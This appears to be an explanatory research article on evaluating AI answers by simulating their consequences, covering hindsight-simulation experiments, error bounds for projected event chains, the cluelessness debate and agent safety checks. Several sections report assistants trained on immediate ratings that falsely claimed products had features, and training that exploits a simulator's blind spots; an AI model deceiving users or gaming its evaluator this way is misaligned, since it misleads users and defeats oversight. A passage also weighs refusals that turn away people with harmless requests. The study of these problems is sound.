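|---|---|---|---|
| The shopper | 90% | 0.8 | 0 |
| A simulator that hasn't seen the conversation | 30% | −0.4 | 0 |
| A simulator that has read and mostly believed it | 80% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Someone who knows the facts | 0% | −1 | 0 |

An immediate rating rewards the lie, but the simulator that hasn't seen the conversation penalises it, even though the simulator's estimate of 30% is wrong. A more persuasive lie wouldn't help the assistant, because the estimate would stay at 30%.

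Keeping the simulator independent removes the reward for persuasion, but not the reward for answers that happen to fit the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator's estimate had been 70% from the start, the lie would have scored 0.4 and beaten the truth. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping a simulation after $N$ steps shrinks quickly as $N$ grows. Their proof doesn't limit the error from a simulator that is wrong about the world, so evidence about that error has to come from experiments.

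### The RLHS experiments

Liang and colleagues built three settings in which an assistant gives advice, on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each case offered three options, each with a price and eight features, and the assistant's information could omit a feature. The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B served as the simulated user, the evaluator and the world model. For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the assistants on 1,200 new cases.

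They measured true utility on the earlier scale, from −1 for a choice that fails the user's requirement to 1 for the cheapest choice that meets it. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, with satisfaction also converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training method and feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, outcomes simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
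| PPO, outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, outcomes simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate ratings, shoppers were almost perfectly satisfied, but they would have been better off buying nothing, which scores 0. With hindsight simulation, they were less satisfied immediately but made better purchases. In the restaurant and course settings, immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight simulation again improved true utility.

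The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who each tried to buy a product with a required feature. Participants rated the assistant once after deciding and again after learning whether a purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight simulation |
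|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants were about equally popular until people found out what they had bought. This is good evidence that training on simulated outcomes can help real people, although the purchases were imaginary and the assistants' replies were generated in advance.

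The test most relevant to Sun and colleagues' claim used the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B, to simulate outcomes. It simulated them less accurately than the larger model, but true utility was 0.12, close to the larger model's 0.18 and far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. So a fairly poor simulator can still be useful. However, the test didn't cover a simulator with bad values or a reason to mislead. The outcome, whether a product has a feature, was also much simpler to simulate than whether teachers will leave a school.

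The models used in these experiments are now old. Liang and colleagues first presented the work at a workshop in 2024, and the version they published in July 2026 still covers the same three settings. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments with current models.

A follow-up by the same group, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, used the same Llama assistants to study what immediate ratings do to honesty. They looked at how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature a shopper wanted:

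| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| The feature is unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |

The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and measured the probability it gave to each answer. They concluded that training had mostly changed what the model claimed, without making it much more confused about the facts. This may help explain why an assistant's own model can work as a simulator. Even after training has made its sales talk unreliable, the model may predict outcomes reasonably well when a separate prompt leaves that talk out.

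### When the projector reads the answer

Liang and colleagues suggest keeping the simulator independent by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. Sun and colleagues' method doesn't do this, because their projector receives both the user's request and the assistant's answer. Suppose the assistant recommends the bonus scheme and makes up the claim that schools with similar schemes saw no change in staff turnover. If the projector treats this claim as true, it will probably leave out the new teachers' resignations, which makes the answer look safer. A false claim has the same effect in the television example when the simulator receives the conversation.

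Nobody has measured how often this happens when a model projects events from an answer, but claims in a prompt can sway a model's predictions, as the false consensus did in He's test on the effects of policies. Sun and colleagues suggest that long, innocent-looking stories can also mislead their projector by hiding a request's harmful intent. If a user's story can mislead the projector, an assistant's confident answer probably can too.

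Removing the answer altogether would not work, because the projector needs it to predict what people might do after reading it. This was easier in the shop example, because an early version of the RLHS paper assumes that the way the world responds to people's actions is "unaffected by the AI's output".

 

Liang and colleagues could rely on that assumption because a sales pitch can't change the number of pixels on a screen. In society, an answer can change the facts it describes. If an assistant tells thousands of customers that their bank is about to fail, enough of them may withdraw their money to make it fail. A simulator that ignored the answer would miss this effect, while one that treated it as true might predict a collapse for the wrong reason.

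### Shared blind spots

A model used as both assistant and projector may also miss the same side effects in both roles, even if nothing in the answer is misleading. Suppose an assistant misses a serious side effect in 10% of its answers. A separate projector with unrelated errors might miss 20% of those side effects, leaving 2% of answers with an unnoticed harm. If the projector is the same model and misses 80% of them, 8% of answers would have an unnoticed harm.

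Wang and colleagues call this common-mode failure and trace it to shared data and internal representations. The nursery's late fees are an example, because a model that recommends the fine would probably also predict that parents will arrive on time.

How much the simulator's own safety matters depends on why the assistant missed the harm. If the model can predict the harm but didn't account for it in its answer, asking the same model for consequences may be enough. This could be why Sun and colleagues' method still helped when GPT-4o-mini was both the assistant and the simulator. If the model predicts people's behavior incorrectly, asking it again is unlikely to help.

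### Training against a fixed simulator

Training makes a simulator's mistakes more dangerous because the training process searches for answers that score well. Suppose a simulator mistakenly gives a very favourable projection to 2% of harmful answers, and its mistakes are independent of one another. If training tries 100 different harmful answers, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets such a projection, and training then makes answers like it more common. This can happen even if the assistant doesn't try to persuade the simulator or know that the simulator is wrong. Wang and colleagues describe the same tendency in planning, where optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a world model predicts too optimistically.

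Sun and colleagues probably put little optimization pressure on their projector, because they prepared the revised answers in advance and then trained Vicuna on them. A developer who rewarded an assistant over many rounds for answers with good projected consequences would face a greater risk.

Updating the simulator during training may not prevent this. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses a similar problem with reward models that developers update during training. It shows mathematically that an assistant trained only to maximise the current reward exploits the reward model's blind spots, and that the resulting feedback loop leads away from what people want. The paper proposes training that accounts for how the assistant's answers will change the reward model. Whether this would work for projections of society is unknown.

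### Making the simulator more independent

The simplest remedy is to use a different model as the projector, ideally from another developer. This should reduce shared errors but won't remove them, since developers train their models on much of the same text. The models in He's test came from two developers, and most of their answers about the daycare fines were wrong.

*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) uses simulators built on several models to replay a user's side of a real conversation. A judge compares each replay with what the user wrote, and the differences help improve the description of the user that the simulators work from. A developer could similarly check projections against records of what happened at schools with bonus schemes, and give agreement with those records more weight than agreement between the models.

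A developer can also separate what the answer recommends from what it claims. One model would read the answer and predict what the head will do, such as introducing the bonus. The projector would receive only that action and facts from staff records or published studies, not the made-up claim about staff turnover. Warnings in the answer could still affect the projection by changing the action the first model predicts. This division resembles RLHS, in which the simulated user chooses a product before the world model simulates the outcome.

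To test whether an answer's confident claims about a scheme's results influence the projector, the developer could write a second version that recommends the same scheme without any such claims. The developer would then run the projector many times on each version, instructing it to assume that the head adopts the scheme. If resignations appear in 40 of 50 projections for the version without the claims but only 15 of 50 for the version with them, the claims are influencing the projections.

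Real outcomes are the most independent source. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes collecting people's judgements over time, not just during the conversation. For the bonus scheme, a developer could contact the school after a year and use the reports to correct the projector. The developer would have to ask teachers and parents as well as the head, who may not know why people left.

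## How errors grow along a projected chain

A projector bases each new event on events it wrote earlier, and nothing corrects its errors until real outcomes arrive. If one of the first three events in the school example would never happen, the 12 events projected from it rest on a false premise, so the error affects 13 of the tree's 39 events.

### Why projections drift

Suppose new teachers really have a 30% chance of getting the weakest classes, but the projector puts it at 50%. Teachers with those classes really have a 40% chance of resigning, which the projector also puts at 50%. For all other new teachers the chance is 10%, and the projector gets this right. The real probability that a new teacher resigns is then

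$$0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 19\%$$

while the projector arrives at

$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 30\%$$

If the projector had been given the correct class assignments and had made errors only in predicting resignations, its estimate would have been 22%. So 3 of the 11 percentage points come from mispredicting how teachers respond. The other 8 come from putting too many teachers in a situation they would not have been in. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) calls the first part response error and the second state-displacement error.

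A language model may be especially prone to displacement because it learns to continue a text in a way that fits what came before. Once a scandal appears in a projection, an inquiry and resignations fit the story better than a quiet return to normal. Nobody appears to have measured how strong this effect is in projections of society.

Drift is a separate problem from the conjunction rule, which makes a long story improbable even if the projector estimates every probability in it correctly.

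### The basic bound

Mathematicians can limit how far a chain drifts if they know how wrong each step can be. They measure the error with total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$TV(p, \hat{p}) = \max_A |p(A) - \hat{p}(A)|$$

Here $p$ is the real distribution, $\hat{p}$ is the predicted one, and $A$ is any event. Suppose a teacher has a 70% chance of staying in her post next term, a 20% chance of changing classes and a 10% chance of leaving. If the projector predicts 65%, 20% and 15%, the total variation is 0.05.

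Let the projector's error be at most $e$ at every step, and let $d_h$ be the total variation distance between the real and projected chains after $h$ steps. To bound $d_{h+1}$, we can use a mixed chain that follows the real world for $h$ steps and then takes its next event from the projector.

- The mixed chain differs from the real one only in the last step, so the distance between them is at most $e$.
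- The mixed chain and the projected chain use the same projector for the last step and differ only in what came before. Applying the same rule to both can't push them further apart, so the distance between them is at most $d_h$.

Together these give $d_{h+1} \le d_h + e$. The chains start from the same answer, so $d_0 = 0$, and after $H$ steps

$$d_H \le H \times e$$

With $e = 0.05$ and $H = 10$, the projected probability of any event within the ten steps is off by at most 0.5. This bound holds even when each step depends on the whole chain before it, so it also covers projectors like the one Sun and colleagues use.

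In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) derive a tighter upper bound on the error by tracking how much the two distributions overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1 - e$ of the overlap, so the error after $H$ steps is at most $1 - (1-e)^H$.

| Error per step | After 3 steps: simple bound | After 3 steps: tighter bound | After 10 steps: simple bound | After 10 steps: tighter bound |
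|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 1 (the maximum) | 0.89 |

The tighter bound is the best possible, because some cases reach it. Suppose a teacher will certainly stay, but the projector assigns a 5% chance to her leaving each term and no chance to her returning. After ten terms, the projected chance that she has left is 40%, but the true chance is zero.

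### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh published a related result, the simulation lemma, in 2002. It is about reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, and it limits the error in a total reward over time instead of the error in one event's probability. In the version that Lobel and Parr give, the same strategy runs in the real environment and in the model, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives later rewards less weight. If $V$ is the real discounted total from a given starting state and $\hat{V}$ is the model's, then

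$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\, \epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the expected reward of a step. The error in predicting the next state, $\epsilon_T$, is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of all possible next states. This sum is twice the total variation, so $e = 0.05$ corresponds to $\epsilon_T = 0.1$.

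An evaluator can read the reward as harm per term. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total discounted harm lies between 0 and 10. If the model knows the harm in every state but has $\epsilon_T = 0.1$, the lemma limits the error to 4.5, and Lobel and Parr's tighter version limits it to 3.1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total can't exceed 100, so the original lemma's limit of 495 is uninformative, but the tighter version limits the error to 83.

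The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ roughly measures how many steps count. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the lemma's limit grows with the square of this number. A wrong state distorts the reward in every later step. For example, if the projector wrongly has a teacher resign in the first term, it also gets her pupils' lost lessons wrong in all later terms. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) suggests that reducing the error will require better training of simulators, not a cleverer proof.

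### What the bound leaves open

The bound describes the worst case, and nobody knows $e$ for a society. Zhao and colleagues found that predictions worsened within a few steps even for office software. Sun and colleagues' projector produces only a few labeled events, not a distribution that could be compared with the real one.

The derivation suggests how to estimate $e$. The mixed chain follows real events until its last step, so $e$ depends on how well the projector continues real histories. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) gives a version of the lemma that sums the average error at each step, so one bad prediction in a rare situation adds little to the total. A developer could take records from schools with bonus schemes, cut them off at some point, and have the projector predict the next term. This would need many similar schools,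 because a single school shows only one outcome and not its probability.

Errors often stay far below the bound. Suppose a teaching post becomes vacant with a probability of 10% each term, and the school fills a vacant post with a probability of 50%. In the long run the post is vacant 17% of the time. A projector that puts the first probability at 15% predicts 23%, and its error never exceeds 7 percentage points, however many terms it projects. The error stays small because vacant posts get filled, whereas in the example of the teacher who never returns, every error is permanent. Projections should therefore be more accurate for things that tend to return to normal than for irreversible changes, which are the ones an evaluator most needs to foresee.

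A projector can also predict an outcome correctly but get its cause wrong. If it predicts that new teachers will leave because of difficult classes, and they leave because of long hours, its estimate of resignations may still be accurate. That estimate is enough to assess the harm but not to revise the AI's answer, since advice about difficult classes won't reduce teachers' hours.

When an evaluator compares two answers, the errors in their projections could add up if they point in opposite directions. They could also cancel, because a projector that overestimates resignations under one bonus scheme probably overestimates them under the other.

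When a harm is rare, even a small error can change the verdict. In the earlier choice between answers A and B, the verdict switched when the probability of a mid-year resignation passed 3.4%. If the projected probability is 1% after three steps, the bound guarantees the right verdict only if the error per step is below about 0.8 percentage points.

### Predicting the outcome directly

A model could avoid drift by skipping the intermediate events and predicting only what the evaluator wants to know, such as how many new teachers will leave within three years. Reinforcement learning has moved partly in this direction. Early systems learned how their environment changed and practised on simulated experience. Wang and colleagues recount that a later system, MuZero, learned to plan without reconstructing what it would observe, and predicted only rewards and other quantities that its search needed.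 They warn that such a model may leave out facts that matter for safety if its rewards don't depend on them.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for direct prediction in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*. They study software agents that write machine-learning programs and must decide which one is worth running, since a single run can take hours. Asking a language model to reason about how each program would run before picking one adds no evidence, because the model bases its reasoning on the task description and code it already had. Lee and colleagues prove that a choice made this way can never beat the best possible direct choice from the same information.

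They also show that a model can predict a whole run well but be bad at choosing the better program. Suppose each program's log has one entry for success and ten unrelated to it. Program 1 succeeds 80% of the time and program 2 only 30%, but the unrelated entries are positive 10% of the time for program 1 and 90% for program 2. A crude model that fits a single rate to all eleven of a program's entries estimates 16% for program 1 and 85% for program 2, so it always picks the worse program. A projector that learned from news articles may have a similar weakness, since most of what makes an article realistic is unrelated to how much harm follows.

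In their experiment, they trained a model with nine billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of programs whose real scores they knew. It picked the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 other pairs, and in 71.5% of the pairs where it had seen neither program before. General-purpose language models were right 53 to 62% of the time. Only the specialised model had trained on real results for these tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of skipping the steps. Before that training, the specialised model was right 54.5% of the time.

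Lee and colleagues point out that the proof compares the best possible rules, so a real model may still need to reason in steps to use what it knows. The test by He on the effects of policies supports this, since the models did better when they reasoned step by step about causes.

Direct prediction of social consequences also lacks training data, because nobody has 5,000 pairs of answers with measured consequences for the people affected. And the head can't learn what to change from an estimate that 29% of new teachers will leave, but might from a chain of events. A developer could write a chain to guide the revision and ask separately for the probability of the outcome that matters most.

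A middle way is to chain fewer, longer steps, which lowers $H$ because $H$ counts steps and not years. For example, a projector could predict three years in three yearly steps instead of 36 monthly ones. If the error is 0.01 per monthly step and 0.08 per yearly step, the simple bound is 0.36 for the monthly chain and 0.24 for the yearly one.

### How far ahead people can forecast

Language models have no long-range record yet, but some human forecasters do. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The 47 forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers. The 34 who took part in 1997 also estimated how likely borders were to change through war, negotiation or secession.

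The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate columns show the score from giving every country the same probability, equal to how often such changes happened. No forecaster could have known that frequency in advance.

| Years ahead | Nuclear weapons: forecasters | Nuclear weapons: base rate | Borders: forecasters | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
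| 10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasters were less accurate further into the future, but they still had some accuracy at 25 years. Over that period, specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. On questions about borders, forecasters beat the base rate by about a third at five years and about an eighth at 25, and specialists did no better than other educated forecasters.

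Accuracy depended at least as much on the subject as on how far ahead the forecast was. A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports how well forecasters ranked cases where a change occurred above cases where none did, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Specialists scored 0.97 on nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, while the score for borders five years ahead was only 0.86.

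These results are probably close to the best that anyone can expect. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a "sporting chance". In Tetlock's earlier research, experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation when they predicted changes of leader, policy and economic indicators, even within five years. The long-range study was also small, forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, and the scale they used had no step between 0 and 10%.

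Other records of long-range forecasts are hard to learn from. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists vague wording among the reasons.

Researchers also disagree about whether long-range social prediction is possible in principle. As Tetlock and colleagues describe it, radical sceptics think that tiny differences can change a society's course, much as small errors in the starting data ruin a weather forecast within weeks. More optimistic researchers reply that many systems have forces that pull them back to a stable state. Both can be right about different things. The number of teaching posts in a town may be predictable for a decade, while one resignation in a small school could depend on a chance conversation.

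### The objection from cluelessness

Some philosophers think that foreseeable effects are a poor guide however well anyone predicts them. James Lenman made the argument in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), against the view that the rightness of an action depends entirely on its consequences. Drawing on MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, it runs roughly like this:

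1. Actions that affect which people are born usually have massive effects that nobody can foresee.
2. Many important actions affect who is born, and a very large number of trivial ones contribute to such actions.
3. The foreseeable effects of all these actions are therefore a drop in the ocean.
4. If the rightness of an action depends on all its effects, we have no idea which of these actions are right.
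5. An adequate ethical theory must be able to guide us, so a theory that judges actions only by their consequences is inadequate.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, rejects the last step because what matters doesn't depend on what we can reliably track. This may rescue the theory, but an evaluator who has to judge answers by their consequences still has to deal with the fourth step.

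Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, illustrates the problem using the example of a person who helps an old lady across the road. This delays them both, and then other people they meet, by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child it is. Everything this child does, and everything that follows from it, then counts among the effects of helping the old lady.

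Greaves argues that such effects don't fade, because the number of changed lives grows with each generation. The actual good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out. If 10,000 unforeseen effects each add or subtract one unit of value at random, the total will typically be about 80 units, either good or bad. Greaves accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one action will actually turn out better than another.

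She replies that the unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator in the next century, but so might not helping her, and we have no more reason to expect one than the other. If both are equally probable, they don't affect the difference in expected value between the two actions, so only the foreseeable effects count.

This reply depends on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and in its general form it does lead to contradictions. For a book of unknown colour, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, while dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves answers that some restricted version must be right, since medical statistics relies on similar reasoning, and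 that it should apply to the stories about the dictator because they match so exactly.

But she thinks the reply fails when three conditions hold together:

- There is some reason to think that one action's unforeseeable effects will tend to be substantially better.
- There is also some reason to think that the other action's will be.
- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

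Greaves gives the example of a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this does harm and that it does good. The arguments aren't symmetric, so there is no basis for giving each side a probability of one half. She calls this complex cluelessness.

She isn't sure how serious the problem is, because choosing a degree or a job has the same structure and most people manage to decide. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

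If Greaves's distinction holds, it suggests that a single answer is easier to judge than a policy of giving everyone the same answer. Telling one head teacher about a shared bonus rather than an individual one will change who meets whom, but nobody has reason to think that these changes favour either scheme. If an assistant recommends individual bonuses to thousands of schools, there are reasons to expect both good and bad lasting effects. Better marks could persuade governments to spend more on weak schools, or competition for marks could drive good teachers out of those schools for a generation. An evaluator would have little basis for weighing these effects against each other, even though a projector can describe both.

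### Choosing an answer despite the errors

One response is to shorten the horizon. A guess of 50% can't be wrong by more than 50 percentage points, so a projection should at least guarantee a smaller error than that. The tighter bound stays below this limit for 13 steps when the error per step is 0.05, but for only three when it is 0.20. A known base rate is harder to beat than a guess of 50%, so the useful horizon will often be even shorter.

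The drawback of stopping after a year is that the evaluator misses any later effects. Comparing the two answers on that year alone assumes that their effects are equally good from then on. This is reasonable if the head can drop the scheme next summer, but not if following one of the answers commits the school to a ten-year contract.

A developer can also keep the long horizon and let the uncertainty grow with distance. Suppose a projector gives resignations a probability of 60% at the tenth step. With an error of 0.05 per step, the real probability could be anywhere between 20% and 100%. To get a single number, the developer could mix the projection with a base rate and give the projection less weight at each step. A weight of $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.6, and a base rate of 20% would give

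$$0.6 \times 60\% + 0.4 \times 20\% = 44\%$$

When ranges widen the further ahead a projection goes, the rule of taking the least favourable end would reject almost every answer in a long enough projection.

In robust decision making, a method from policy analysis, analysts write down many different futures, work out how each option would do in each one, and look for an option that does reasonably well in most of them. This doesn't require a single best forecast. The table shows, using invented numbers, how many pupils would fall behind under each of three answers to the head teacher.

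| Answer | Teachers are easy to find | Teachers are scarce | Marks depend mostly on pupils' homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for each teacher | 1 | 30 | 12 |
| Shared bonus | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| No bonus | 5 | 5 | 5 |

One way to choose is by regret, the difference between an option's result and the best result possible in the same future. The largest regret is 25 pupils for the individual bonus, 4 for no bonus, and 1 for the shared bonus. The shared bonus is therefore the robust choice, although it is not the sole best option in any future. Under the worst-case rule, the choice would instead be no bonus, because that saves one pupil if teachers are scarce.

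Drift matters less when a simulation uses a list of possible futures, because no single chain has to come true. But the result depends on which futures are on the list. If one language model writes them all, they may all leave out the same possibilities.

A stricter approach accepts a conclusion only if it holds under every reasonable set of probabilities. The maximality rule permits any option unless another has a higher expected value under every such set. If it is reasonable to consider any one of the three futures in the table almost certain, the rule permits all three answers and gives the head no guidance. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* argues that many priorities that effective altruists have proposed are hard to reconcile with this rule, given the great importance of indirect effects that nobody can work out.

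Answers that are easy to reverse have a further advantage. The assistant could advise the head to try the shared bonus in one subject for a year and then decide. The trial would provide new evidence, which Lee and colleagues argue no amount of prediction can do. The next projection would start from what the teachers actually did, so the errors in the first year's projection would not carry over.

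## How a wrong forecast becomes a wrong verdict

A projection can be far off and still lead to the right verdict. In the school head's earlier choice, answer A leaves 30 pupils behind with probability $p$ and one otherwise, while answer B always leaves two behind. A has the lower expected harm if $p$ is below 3.4%. The table shows four ways a projector could get $p$ wrong.

| Real $p$ | Projected $p$ | Better answer | Answer chosen | Extra pupils left behind, on average |
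|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | B | B | 0 |
| 3% | 4% | A | B | 0.13 |
| 1% | 10% | A | B | 0.71 |
| 10% | 1% | B | A | 1.90 |

The 40-point error does no harm because both figures are on the same side of the threshold. The one-point error reverses the verdict but does little harm, because the two answers are almost equally harmful near the threshold. Errors that cross the threshold by a wide margin do more harm, and here underestimating the risk by nine points does more than twice as much harm as overestimating it by nine.

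Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which option ranks as safest. Their test compares the decisions that follow from two versions of a world model and counts an error only if they differ. Nobody has a correct model of society to compare with, but a developer can vary a projected probability and note where the verdict changes. If the projected value of $p$ is 1%, choosing A is right unless the real probability is more than three times as high.

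### Errors that cancel

When an evaluator compares two answers, only the difference between their projected harms matters. Let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the real harms and $e_A$ and $e_B$ the projector's errors. The projected difference is

$$(H_A + e_A) - (H_B + e_B) = (H_A - H_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

Suppose an individual bonus would cause eight resignations and a shared bonus five, and the projector overestimates both by four. It predicts twelve and nine, so it still ranks the shared bonus first and gets the difference between them right. But a rule that rejects any answer with more than ten expected resignations would wrongly reject the individual bonus.

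The errors in the two forecasts usually cancel only in part. If each error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. If the errors are bell-shaped and $\sigma$ is four resignations, the projector would rank the wrong scheme first about 30% of the time with uncorrelated errors, but about 5% of the time with a correlation of 0.9. A developer can raise the correlation by using the same projector, instructions and background facts for both answers. This doesn't remove an error that affects only one answer, such as a made-up claim in its text.

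### False alarms

Suppose an evaluator flags an answer whenever the projector rates at least one of its 39 events as a serious threat. The answer is harmless, but each event has a 5% chance of getting that rating by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{39} \approx 86\%$$

A projector that rates 95% of harmless events correctly would still flag most harmless answers. To flag only 5% of them, it could get no more than about one harmless event in 760 wrong.

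Real mistakes probably come in clusters, because one wrongly predicted event leads to others. If the 39 events formed 13 groups of three that were always right or wrong together, the chance of flagging a harmless answer would fall to 49%. If the evaluator instead flagged an answer only when it found at least five serious threats, and mistakes were independent, it would flag only about 4% of harmless answers, but it would also pass a harmful answer with a single grave consequence.

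Keeping only the most severe events makes the problem worse. On average, about two of the 39 events are wrongly rated as severe, and those two would fill two of the three places in a list of the three most severe, without most of the 37 harmless events that surround them in the full list. With 120 events, there would be about six mistakes, enough to fill the short list. Sun and colleagues rank events by both severity and likelihood, which helps only if the projector rates its mistaken threats as unlikely.

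False alarms also outnumber correct warnings when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 1% of answers are harmful, and a check catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 answers:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 harmless answers | 990 | 8,910 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 warnings are correct, about 8%. On a benchmark where half of the answers are harmful, 90% of the same check's warnings would be correct. A good benchmark score is therefore little evidence that most warnings will be correct in use.

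If the assistant refuses every flagged answer, 990 people lose help they could have had safely. Some will ask elsewhere, and others will act without advice, like the woman who can't get her antidepressant. In this example, refusing makes sense only if stopping one harmful answer is worth turning away eleven people with harmless requests. A warning would harm each person less than a refusal, but eleven out of twelve warnings would be wrong, and users would probably learn to skip them, including the correct ones.

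### Missed harms

Rare harms can escape a projector that makes no mistakes at all. If an outcome has a 1% chance and an evaluator samples 50 futures, the chance that it appears in none of them is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 61\%$$

If an outcome has a 1% chance of happening, the evaluator would need to simulate 299 futures for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears once in 50 simulated futures, the obvious estimate is 2%, twice the real figure.

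If none of 50 futures included a mid-year resignation, an evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence only that $p$ is below 5.8%, which isn't enough to decide between A and B. These figures also assume that the projector produces events in the right proportions. Asking the projector directly for rare disasters would find more of them but also cause more false alarms.

### Giving forecasts to software agents

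The most thorough test of the path from forecast to decision comes from Zhao and colleagues. Their agents did office work on a computer, under rules about which tools, files and information they could use, or household tasks in a simulator. The researchers compared three ways of using predictions:

- **None.** The agent acts on its own judgement.
- **Optional.** The agent can ask a world model what a planned action would lead to, and may ignore the reply.
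- **Required.** The world model checks actions before the agent carries them out. A guard blocks those that look too risky, the agent proposes something else, and the guard checks that too.

Four models served as the agents, and in the main comparison each model also made its own predictions. Each cell below gives the results with no predictions, optional predictions and required predictions, in that order. The office columns show scores from 0 to 100, and the last column shows the percentage of household tasks the agent completed with confirmed safety.

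| Agent | Office: keeping to safety rules | Office: completing the task | Household: safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

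Zhao and colleagues conclude that involving predictions more closely doesn't steadily improve safety. This holds for the household tasks, where the required check clearly helped only Gemini. In the office tasks, however, the check raised the safety scores of all four models by 3 to 10 points, and three of them completed somewhat less of their work.

Some of the household differences may be due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of safe successes fell by 5.5 points when predictions were optional, even though it never used the world model.

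The other agents also made little use of the option, consulting the world model in at most 16% of household tasks. All four agents consulted it in 25 to 47% of office tasks. They changed their next action after about nine in ten of these office consultations, but the recorded rate of turning an unsafe action into a safe one was between 0 and 20%. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) also found that many agents seldom consulted a world model even when it would have helped, and that more capable models did so less often. Those that did often considered only one possible future or overrode the simulation with their own confident reasoning.

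In office work, Qwen's safety score rose by 8 points when it made the required predictions itself, but by only 3 to 4 points when Gemini or DeepSeek made them. A predictor from another developer may still help against shared blind spots, but in this test its independence didn't make up for other differences between the predictors.

The required check increased token use more than sixfold on office tasks and about threefold on household tasks. An office task took about 135,000 tokens without predictions, 288,000 with optional ones and 850,000 with required ones.

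### High accuracy with missed risks

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately, using recorded runs and seven models. Each model received the situation and a planned action, then predicted whether that action or a particular later one in the recording would break a safety rule.

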